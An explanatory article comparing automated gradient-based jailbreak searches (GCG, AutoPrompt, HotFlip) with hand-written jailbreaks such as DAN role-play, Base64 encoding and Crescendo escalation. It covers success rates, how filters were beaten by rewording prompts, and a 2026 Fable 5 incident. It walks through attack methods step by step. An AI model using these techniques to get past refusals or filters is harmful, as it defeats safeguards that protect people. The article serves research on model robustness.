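# Automated jailbreak attacks on language models compared with hand-written ones

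## What are jailbreaks, and what does it mean to search for one automatically?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the first ones by hand, often as a role-play in which the model speaks as a character without rules. The best known of these is called DAN. Since 2023, researchers have also used algorithms to search for jailbreaks by trying inputs, scoring them and keeping the better ones.

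A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes a reply by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the sequence and predicting again. The probability of a whole phrase is therefore the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second given the first, and so on.

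In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University described the two stages in which developers train such a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of internet text, including much that its developers don't want it to repeat. They then train it further on chosen examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and from a few of these the model learns to refuse harmful requests in general. This works well in ordinary use, but in Kolter's view the knowledge is still there, "plastered over" with an intention not to reveal it, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to reveal it anyway.

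### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Writers often confuse jailbreaking with a related attack, prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison objected to this in a March 2024 post and defined both terms. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. By his definitions, jailbreaks try to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection targets an application built on a model, where the developer's trusted instructions and someone else's untrusted text end up in the same input.

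In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's own rules. This differs from prompt injection, where the attack comes from text the model is processing, and the user breaks no rule and may not know what happened. For example, a web page might contain a line that gets an AI assistant to finish every summary with a poem about cheese. Prompt injection can also do much more serious harm. Willison describes a 2024 demonstration in which Johann Rehberger used a web page to attack an AI agent that could operate a computer, aiming to make it download and run a program.

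Some sources don't separate jailbreaking from prompt injection in this way. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, and Schneier's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) uses "prompt injection" for what Willison would call jailbreaks. Real Python points out that the two can also overlap in practice, because text planted by an outsider can contain a jailbreak. The same search algorithm can also serve both purposes. Kolter described automatically tuning a string so that a model obeys a passage instead of treating it as data. The measurements still need to be kept separate, because jailbreak tests count answers to forbidden requests, while prompt injection tests count cases where the model followed an outsider's instructions.

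### Access, success and reach

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can compute exactly how a change in the input would alter the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT mostly allow only black-box access.

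Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the attack obtains a compliant answer. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how successes were counted. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues tested adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens added after a request, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One suffix succeeded on 47.4 percent of 388 requests. When they tried four suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate was 86.6 percent. The lower figure is the relevant one for an attacker with a single try. For Google's PaLM-2, they also sampled eight answers per attempt and counted a success if any one complied.

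A universal attack is one text that works on many different requests. Zou and colleagues developed a single suffix on 25 requests, then tested it on 100 others not used in the search. It worked on 84 percent of the new requests with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Companies still distinguish universal jailbreaks from narrower ones. Willison (2026) reports Anthropic's position that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for its model Claude Mythos, and that the jailbreak that prompted a US government response was potentially a "narrow, non-universal" one.

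A jailbreak transfers when it works on a model other than the one the attacker developed it on. This matters because an attacker who lacks full access to a closed model can search on an open model instead, then paste the result into the closed one.

### Search as lowering a number

An algorithm can't improve an input without a score. The usual score is a loss, a number that falls as the wanted answer becomes more likely:

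loss = −log p(target opening | input)

The search targets only the opening of a compliant answer, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Targeting one complete answer would be needlessly strict because any request has many acceptable answers, and a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to answer.

Suppose developers have trained a toy model to refuse pancake recipes. With one suffix, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 as the first token, then "here" 0.9 and "is" 0.8. The product is 0.00072, and the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the product, is 7.24. Another suffix raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5, which raises the product to 0.36 and lowers the loss to 1.02, so the search keeps the new suffix. A low loss doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. Zou and colleagues note that a suffix telling the model to forget the request and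 tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely, which is why their target repeats the request.

The trouble with improving step by step is that a search can get stuck. Imagine a suffix with two slots, each holding either "red" or "blue", and these losses:

| Suffix | Loss |
|---|---|
| red red | 3 |
| red blue | 5 |
| blue red | 5 |
| blue blue | 1 |

A search that changes one word at a time and accepts only improvements will never leave "red red", because changing either word raises the loss from 3 to 5. This is a local minimum, a point better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. The result depends on the starting point. From "red blue", the same search tries both possible changes, takes the better one and arrives at "blue blue".

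Researchers who attacked image classifiers, the programs that label what a picture shows, had met this problem years earlier. Their standard method was projected gradient descent. It computes the gradient (the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes), shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that helps the attack, pulls back any pixel that has strayed too far from the original picture, and repeats. The 2017 paper *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* states that the attack works if and only if it starts in the "basin of attraction" of some adversarial example, meaning the region from which the steps lead to an input that fools the classifier. The chance of success from one random start therefore equals the share of the permitted region that such basins cover. If they cover 20 percent, one start has a 20 percent chance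 of success, and ten independent starts have about an 89 percent chance of at least one success.

Random restarts became routine for this reason. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most image attacks benefit from them, especially against models trained to resist attack. In *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025), starting from ten random points and keeping the best result also raised the success rate. However, starting points scattered across the space of images may all produce similar outputs from the classifier. On one hardened model, *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) measured an average distance of 0.38 between the outputs for uniformly drawn starts, compared with 6.41 for starts chosen to make the outputs differ.

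The most thorough study of what restarts find is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They took five images from each of two standard collections and ran the attack on each image from 100,000 random starting points. An attack on a classifier raises the loss on the correct label, so its peaks correspond to the valleys in a jailbreak search. The runs ended in many different places, about as far apart as random points, and the loss dipped along a straight line between two of them, so these were separate peaks. Yet their heights were nearly identical, with no outliers.

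For an attacker, that result means a large supply of distinct attacks of about equal strength. For the defender, Mądry and colleagues concluded that if no gradient-based search finds much stronger attacks than this one, a network trained to withstand it should withstand the rest, and they wrote that secure networks were "within reach". Six years later Kolter, who had worked on the same problem, judged that the field had made very little progress, because the defences reduced accuracy so much that nobody chose to use them.

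### Why text is harder

Images suit this kind of search because a pixel's brightness can change slightly. Brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) shows that this restriction matters little. The method treats brightness as continuous during the search, then rounds the result. When rounding weakened the attack, adjusting one pixel value at a time always repaired it.

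Tokens have no such in-between values. The vocabulary is a numbered list, and token 500 is not a slightly smaller version of token 501. The model converts each token into a list of continuous numbers, its embedding, which an attacker with the weights can easily optimise. But the solution corresponds to no actual token, as Kolter explained, and a public chatbot accepts text, not embeddings. Trying every possible suffix is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows roughly 10^89 suffixes of 20 tokens.

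For a while this difficulty made models look safe. The text attacks available in early 2023 mostly failed against models with refusal training, either because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes a way to tell which. The researchers first searched a small space of prompts exhaustively to find ones that made a model produce a certain rare output. Then they ran the existing attacks over the same space. The attacks missed prompts that were known to work, so their earlier failures were little evidence that the models were robust.

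### The claim of July 2023

A month later, Zou and colleagues published a search method that worked, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and then tests them. On their project page, they argued that hand-written jailbreaks take substantial effort to design and that providers can often patch them easily, whereas automation makes it possible to create "a virtually unlimited number of such attacks". They also said that the resulting strings transfer to closed chatbots. Any one of these claims, about how many attacks can be made, how easily they can be patched and whether they transfer, could be true without the others.

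There was little evidence about how many different suffixes would work for the same request, and nobody had counted them. Zou and colleagues ran many searches, but mostly for different targets, and their transfer tests used three short suffixes from three runs. They suggest that one fairly readable suffix may be "just one of a large handful of possible prompts", which is well short of unlimited. Kolter added that the search sometimes found a phrase that users had already discovered by hand, and he took this as a hint that there might be fewer working strings than it seems.

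The comparison on patching was not quite fair, because it set a single hand-written prompt against the whole class of automated ones. A provider can easily block any one known string, whether a person or a program wrote it. The researchers had warned the companies before publication, and as far as Kolter could tell, the only response was a filter for the exact string in the article. Schneier made the better argument at the time, that OpenAI could patch that example but there were "infinitely more where that came from". Whether automated jailbreaks are harder to patch therefore depends on how many there are and how easily an attacker can replace a string once it stops working.

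Suffixes found by searching on open models unexpectedly worked on commercial ones too. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* reports that the group had not set out to attack commercial systems, but Zifan Wang tried a suffix from an open model on ChatGPT while they were discussing the results, and it worked. Counted the same way, the success rate was 86.6 percent on GPT-3.5 but only 2.1 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that the difference was partly because Vicuna, the main open model they searched on, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

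The experiment also did not compare how widely the two kinds of attack work. It tested no role-play prompts, and the only hand-written attack it included for comparison was an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", which worked 5.7 percent of the time on GPT-3.5. The automated attack also had some human help. When the suffixes failed against GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request by hand, and the model then complied with nearly all of them.

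## How do hand-written jailbreaks work, and how long do they last?

People who write jailbreaks by hand usually work without the model's weights. They send a prompt, read the reply and reword whatever failed. This has produced a few families of jailbreak: role-play, fictional framing, requests disguised in a code or another language, and conversations that approach the forbidden subject gradually. Kumari's November 2026 news overview, *Explained*, still lists role-play, disguise and gradual escalation among the main methods.

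### Role-play and competing objectives

In the DAN prompt, short for "do anything now", the user asks ChatGPT to play a character and tells it repeatedly that this character doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Some versions add a game in which the character loses points for each refusal. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects many related prompts. Some replace the character with a pretend developer mode. Others have two characters answer, one normally and one always giving the opposite answer. In fictional framing, the user invents a world and puts the request inside it, so that the harmful answer becomes part of the story.

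In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two hypotheses about why jailbreaks work. They called the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text in a likely way, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation.

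The toy model refuses to give pancake recipes. Suppose a user asks for one and also asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful sentence of agreement. That second request is harmless, so the model follows it. In the text the model learned from, a refusal almost never comes after such a sentence, so the most likely continuation is now the recipe. An automated search exploits the same weakness when it lowers the loss on "Sure, here is", but it looks for tokens that make the opening probable instead of asking for it in words.

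Wei and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered. GPT-4 complied with 22 percent of 32 harmful requests when the prompt dictated an agreeable opening, but with only 6 percent when the dictated opening was "Hello!". A list of rules against the usual phrases of refusal worked on 25 percent, and the same list with its rules inverted worked on none. These differences amount to five and eight answers, so they support the hypothesis but don't measure the effect precisely. DAN uses both methods, giving the model instructions about the character and dictating how each reply should begin.

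### Encoding, and training that covers too little

Wei and colleagues called their second hypothesis mismatched generalization. A large model learns ciphers, rare languages and odd formats during pretraining, while safety training uses far fewer examples, probably most of them in plain prose. The model can therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of writing any data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read it, and complied with 34 percent of the requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3 percent, mostly because it couldn't decode the question. A popular role-play prompt called AIM, by contrast, worked less often on the newer model, succeeding on 75 percent of requests with GPT-4 and 97 percent with GPT-3.5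 Turbo. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone would not solve the problem, because greater ability had made GPT-4 more open to some kinds of attack.

The strongest attacks combined several tricks. One dictated how the model's reply should begin, banned refusals, and added encoding and formatting demands. It succeeded on 94 percent of the requests with GPT-4 and 81 percent with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this with the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can still succeed together.

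The results for Claude also show that training against one family of attacks doesn't stop the others. Every role-play prompt failed, and Claude even refused a harmless control question inside the role-play text, which suggests it had learned to reject the format itself. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked. Counting a success whenever any attack works favors the attacker, but a person can try 28 prompts in an afternoon.

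These remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training of closed models, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the specific reasons for such failures are still not understood well enough. Wei and colleagues also counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. That matters because, according to *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), only two of the 38 jailbreaks in a 2024 evaluation achieved meaningful success while keeping the model's answers reasonably good.

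### Gradual escalation

All of these attacks fit into one message, but *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a method, Crescendo, that needs several. The user opens with a harmless question on a related topic, asks about something in the model's reply, and continues in small steps. With the toy model, the conversation might start with the history of breakfast and reach pancakes only because the model mentioned them. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

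They tested the explanation on Llama-2 70B with a mild goal, getting it to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They measured compliance as the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" instead of "I", which usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot". The full conversation had two questions about the history of swearing, followed by a request that referred to the word only as "it".

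| Conversation | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|
| Both history questions, then the request | 99.9% |
| Second history question only, then the request | 17.3% |
| Both history questions, then a request that says which word it means | under 1% |

In the last row, the build-up was the same, but the attack failed when the user stated the goal outright. Crescendo relies on the model's own earlier replies to supply the forbidden content. Each user message looks innocent, so a filter that checks only those messages has trouble catching the attack.

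Russinovich and colleagues then ran the attack by hand on ten tasks and seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-3. They reported success in all but one of the 70 combinations, although a filter on Gemini's output caught two answers. They limited themselves to four attempts per task, but in most attempts they reworded messages the model had refused and sent them again, so the attack took more work than the four-attempt limit suggests.

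Crescendo also shows that a hand-written method can be automated. Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions and tested this version against GPT-4 itself. It succeeded at least once in ten runs on 49 of 50 tasks, with an average success rate of 56.2 percent.

Both of Wei and colleagues' hypotheses apply to multi-turn attacks. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) points out that a model has to follow instructions across the whole conversation to be helpful, while safety training has contained few conversations of this kind. The results of *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) fit that account. It tested a model trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Earlier work had found that such training cut the success of unfamiliar single-message attacks to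 an average of 3.8 percent, but automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2 percent of the time. The gap is probably a little smaller than these figures suggest, because another language model did the scoring and the researchers found that its judgments didn't always match their definition of success. They repeated five of the attacks by hand to confirm that they worked.

### How long shared prompts last

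Most evidence on the lifetime of hand-written jailbreaks comes from Shen and colleagues. They searched Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets for prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 15,140 prompts they found, they classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly using the labels users had given them. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

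The 1,405 prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for over 100 days. The busiest, on Discord, shared 36 prompts over 250 days and adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, and they were longest in the months when OpenAI released updated models. Users may have been adding text to get past new protections, but Shen and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between length and success (0.156).

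To trace how prompts evolved, Shen and colleagues sorted those with similar wording into 131 groups, which they call "communities". About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. These lasted 42 days on average and appeared in two sources, while the larger groups lasted 208 days and appeared in seven. The group around the original DAN prompt first appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and its last new post came that October. Another group took 109 days to spread from Discord to public websites, apparently because its users had asked one another to keep it private to avoid detection.

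Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts last longer because people keep sharing and varying them. This is plausible, but on GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 largest groups succeeded only slightly more often on average (68.5 percent) than a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups (64.4 percent). Sixteen of those 129 succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, so a prompt could evidently stop appearing while it still worked very well. Large groups may also seem to last longer because the more posts there are, the further apart the first and last are likely to be.

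To measure the success rates, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and paired each with 390 questions from 13 forbidden categories. They tested each pair five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. Five of the prompts succeeded over 95 percent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

These numbers look more alarming than they are, for two reasons. First, GPT-3.5 answered 41 percent of the questions with no jailbreak at all, because some categories, such as legal opinions and political lobbying, covered questions it seldom refused. The effect of a jailbreak is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where GPT-3.5 answered 5.3 percent without a jailbreak, 51.7 percent with an average one and all of them with the best one. Second, a prompt had been in circulation for 240 days, but the main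 test used fixed model versions from March 2023, so the result does not show that the prompt had worked on every version of ChatGPT released since.

### What happened when OpenAI responded

Shen and colleagues could measure the effect of a fix because OpenAI keeps dated versions of its models available. They ran the same 55 prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
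|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The jailbreaks' success rates changed very little between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5. In the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts (70.9 percent) fell below a 10 percent success rate. The first column shows that the model had not become more cautious about the questions themselves, but with the failed jailbreaks attached, it refused even to work out 1 + 1. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text, regardless of the question.

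If the safeguard recognised the text, changing the text might be enough to get past it. Shen and colleagues used software to insert random typos into the prompts. The success rate of the most effective prompt rose from 47.7 percent to 51.7 percent with 1 percent of the words changed, 77.8 percent with 5 percent changed and 85.7 percent with 10 percent changed. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised it to 60 percent, and having ChatGPT reword them raised it to as much as 71.4 percent. The average prompt recovered less, rising from 10.3 percent to 38.8 percent with 5 percent typos but only to 27.9 percent with 10 percent, perhaps because more typos also made some prompts harder for the model to follow. Beating a prompt's original success rate usually took fewer than ten tries, and four or fewer for the most effective prompts.

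The safeguard was a real improvement, and most prompts never regained their old success rates, but it didn't make the attacks behind them obsolete. Random typos require no insight into how a filter works, and a person who can see which part of a prompt failed and rewrite it has better options. Three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded unchanged more than 80 percent of the time on the November version, as one would expect if OpenAI had built the safeguard mainly from well-known examples.

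People can also change an attack to get past a patch, which weakens the contrast that Zou and colleagues drew in 2023 between hand-written and automated attacks. An algorithm's advantage would have to come from how little effort it takes to produce replacements and how much they differ from the text already blocked.

### Jailbreaks and fixes in 2025 and 2026

Shen and colleagues' results come from models that are long out of date. Most of the recent evidence consists of individual cases, which can show that a method worked but not how often.

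The best-documented case involves Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Almost immediately after the launch, a hacker claimed to have broken the model with prompts alone, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

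Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a more consequential jailbreak that got around some of the cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the model. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. In Anthropic's account, which IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reprints, the method was essentially a plain request to look for and fix flaws in existing software, unlike the 555-token role-play. Anthropic argued that the results were minor and that other public models could produce them too, but a person had still got past heavily tested safeguards without disguising the request.

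Fable 5 returned on July 1, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate model that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The 19 days between the order and the return include the government's review, so they don't measure how long the fix took. The response was still much quicker than in 2023, when the DAN family of jailbreaks had been public for about ten months before the November version of GPT-3.5 blocked most of them.

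The 99 percent is the company's own figure and applies to the technique in Amazon's report. Shen and colleagues' experiment gives good reason to ask how well the classifier would catch reworded versions. It may well do better than OpenAI's 2023 safeguard, since Anthropic trained it to catch a type of behaviour and not just a familiar text. The new, broader filter also blocks more harmless requests in everyday coding, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

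Hand-written jailbreaks still circulate much as they did in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a forum user who posted a set of jailbreaks for Claude on March 31, 2026, and was selling a hacking tool built around them by June 21. The evidence that the jailbreaks worked well comes largely from the seller.

Anthropic calls full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible". Its stated aim is to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to find and to shut down successful ones quickly. To help with this, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days and has set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. Developers then have to decide which reports to deal with first. Kumari describes a scoring system for this from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic.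 The system rates a jailbreak on what new capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easily others could discover it.

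## How does a gradient-based attack find a working string?

Zou and colleagues' algorithm, GCG, starts from an arbitrary suffix and changes one token at a time. At each step, the program uses the gradient to estimate roughly which replacements would lower the loss, then runs the model on several hundred of them to find the one that lowers it most. Computing the gradient requires white-box access.

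### One step of the search

The attacker begins by choosing a request and a target opening. For the toy model, the target might be "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". The suffix has a fixed length, 20 tokens in Zou and colleagues' experiments, and can start as anything, such as a row of exclamation marks. The attacker tries to lower the loss described earlier, which here is −log p(target | request + suffix).

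The attack uses the gradient to narrow down which token replacements to try. Trying every token in every position and keeping the best replacement would be more direct, but far too slow. For a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, changing a single token would take 600,000 runs of the model.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but tokens can only be swapped whole. GCG gets around this by representing each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token in use is 1 and the others are 0. The model multiplies this list by its table of embeddings, and the multiplication also works with fractions. An attacker can therefore calculate how the loss would begin to change if another token's entry rose slightly above 0, even though the resulting mixture can't be entered as text.

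Suppose the gradient at one position is 0.3 for the current word, "red", and −0.8 for "blue". Replacing "red" with "blue" removes one unit of "red" and adds one unit of "blue", so the predicted change in the loss is −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1. One forward and one backward pass through the model give such a prediction for all 600,000 replacements.

With Zou and colleagues' settings, a step of GCG then goes like this:

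1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient.
3. Make 512 candidates. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate to get its exact loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

The shortlists hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 replacements, so each step tests about a tenth of them. A full search of 500 steps takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations. Because the replacements to test are drawn at random, two searches from the same starting text can end with different suffixes.

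For a worked example, suppose the current suffix gives the pancake target a probability of 0.01, which is a loss of 4.61, and the step draws only three candidates:

| Replacement | Predicted change in loss | Actual probability of target | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third word becomes "kettle" | −0.6 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Seventh word becomes "purple" | −1.4 | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| Twelfth word becomes "Tuesday" | −0.3 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

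The gradient ranks "purple" first and "Tuesday" last, but "purple" halves the target's probability, while "Tuesday" makes the target five times as likely. Choosing by the gradient alone would have made the suffix worse. GCG runs the model on all three candidates and keeps "Tuesday", so the gradient only has to be good enough to get some useful tokens onto the shortlist.

The gradient can mispredict the effect of replacing a token because it measures the slope of the loss only at the current suffix. Replacing a token moves to a different point, and the loss may have started rising along the way. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, treat this gap as the main obstacle for gradient attacks on text. They point out that if the predictions were accurate, a shortlist of one token would be enough, and the hundreds of evaluations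 at each step would be unnecessary.

The published algorithm compares the candidates with one another but not with the suffix they came from, so it moves to the best candidate even if that raises the loss. This can help it escape a local minimum. In the earlier toy example, a search that accepted only improvements would stay stuck at "red red", which has a loss of 3. GCG would accept a move to a loss of 5, and from there it could reach "blue blue", which has a loss of 1. It can still get stuck in a local minimum, because after a move that raises the loss, the best replacement is often the one that undoes it.

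### One suffix for many requests

The search described so far produces a suffix for one request on one model. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over several requests and keep the candidate with the lowest total. Suppose one candidate has a loss of 0.5 on the pancake request and 6.0 on the waffle request, while another has a loss of 2.5 on each. The search keeps the second candidate because its total is 5.0 rather than 6.5, although the first is better for the pancake request.

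The attack also sums the gradients for all the requests to produce the shortlists. Zou and colleagues limit the size of each gradient before adding them, so that a request with a very large gradient doesn't determine the shortlist alone. They got better results by adding requests gradually than by starting with all of them. The search begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones.

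The same sum can include several models. Their gradients can be added directly only if the models share a vocabulary, so that the five-hundredth entry is the same token in each. The smaller and larger versions of Vicuna share one, and Zou and colleagues searched on both at once to get suffixes they could try on other models.

All this makes the search take more computation, because each candidate has to run on every request. With 25 requests and one model, a full step takes 12,800 evaluations, and 500 steps would take 6.4 million, although the gradual start reduces that number somewhat. The attacker has to run the search only once, and anyone can then reuse the finished suffix.

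### Earlier methods, and why they failed on chat models

Zou and colleagues say that most of GCG already existed. The one-hot gradient comes from *HotFlip* by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), who used it to fool a program that sorted news stories into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from world news to science and technology. On average, the attack changed about 4 percent of a story's characters. HotFlip used the gradient to predict the effect of each possible change, and ranked the changes without first running the program on each one.

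In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for strings that would work on any input. These strings were the forerunners of GCG's universal suffix. They attacked a model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Adding a trigger reduced the model's accuracy from 89.94 percent to 0.55 percent on pairs where the second sentence did follow.

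Exact scoring came a year later in *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which wasn't designed as an attack. The researchers wanted to find out what language models had learned in pretraining, and suspected that prompts written by people failed to reveal some of it. Their method shortlists replacements for one position, runs the model on each and keeps the best. To make the model RoBERTa judge film reviews, it put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review, followed by a blank for the model to fill in. RoBERTa judged 91 percent of reviews correctly with this prompt, compared with 85 percent with a sensible prompt written by the researchers.

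By 2023, researchers had already searched for odd strings that control a model, but the searches rarely worked on models with refusal training. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* tested two methods of finding 30 tokens that would make a model print a short toxic phrase. The better one, ARCA, refines AutoPrompt by computing the gradient at several possible tokens instead of only the current one. It succeeded 84 percent of the time on GPT-2, an older model without chat or refusal training, and 61 percent on a chat version of LLaMA without refusal training. On Vicuna, which had refusal training, ARCA succeeded 8 percent of the time and the other method, GBDA, 1 percent.

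Part of the difficulty was the distance between the adversarial tokens and the model's reply. A chatbot adds fixed markers after the user's message, so the attacker doesn't control the text immediately before the reply. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that the attacker did. When the researchers moved the adversarial tokens from after the question to before it, farther from the reply, ARCA's success on LLaMA dropped from 61 percent to 2 percent.

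The searches were also weak. On GPT-2, which should have been the easy case, ARCA solved 11.1 percent and GBDA 3.1 percent of the tests for which the researchers had already found solutions by brute force. With ten times as many tokens to change, they still solved only 30.6 and 9.5 percent.

The researchers had another reason to doubt that Vicuna and similar models were safe. Some models accept pictures as well as text, so the old image attacks apply, and these worked every time on all four models the researchers tried. Since a picture reaches the language model as embeddings, some embeddings clearly could make it write harmful text. The researchers conjectured that a better search would find words that did the same. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also worked on GCG, which confirmed the conjecture a month later.

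Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody did this sooner because people were still thinking about text classifiers, where an attack proves little if it changes what the text means. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review, for example, should change the verdict. Having to preserve meaning limits attacks a lot. When Ebrahimi and colleagues let HotFlip swap whole words only for close equivalents, it succeeded on just 41 reviews, or 2 percent. Jailbreaks don't have this limit, because a model is supposed to refuse a forbidden request whatever text is added to it.

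### How well GCG worked in 2023

GCG's main change to AutoPrompt seems minor. AutoPrompt picks a position and then looks for the best token to put there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions at once. Zou and colleagues compared the two on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open models of that year, with the same number of candidates per step:

| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
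|---|---|---|---|
| Print an exact harmful string | Vicuna | 25% | 88% |
| Print an exact harmful string | Llama-2 | 3% | 57% |
| Comply, with a separate suffix for each request | Vicuna | 95% | 99% |
| Comply, with a separate suffix for each request | Llama-2 | 45% | 56% |
| Comply with 100 new requests, using one suffix | Vicuna | 98% | 98% |
| Comply with 100 new requests, using one suffix | Llama-2 | 35% | 84% |

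The first test is the hardest. The model has to print a given string, 16 tokens long on average, word for word, so nobody has to judge whether an answer counts. GCG has a very large lead on this test. This is probably because most positions have no good replacement at any given step, and AutoPrompt tries replacements at only one position per step, whether or not a good one exists there.

For real requests, however, GCG's better search made a clear difference only on Llama-2. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did as well as GCG, so a three-year-old algorithm could already jailbreak that model once somebody gave it the right target. That target, "Sure, here is", is evidently much easier to get out of a model than a particular harmful sentence.

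On Llama-2, one suffix shared by 25 requests worked on 88 percent of them, while suffixes made for individual requests worked only 56 percent of the time. One would expect the tailored suffixes to do better, but the 88 percent figure comes from a single suffix, so luck may have played a part.

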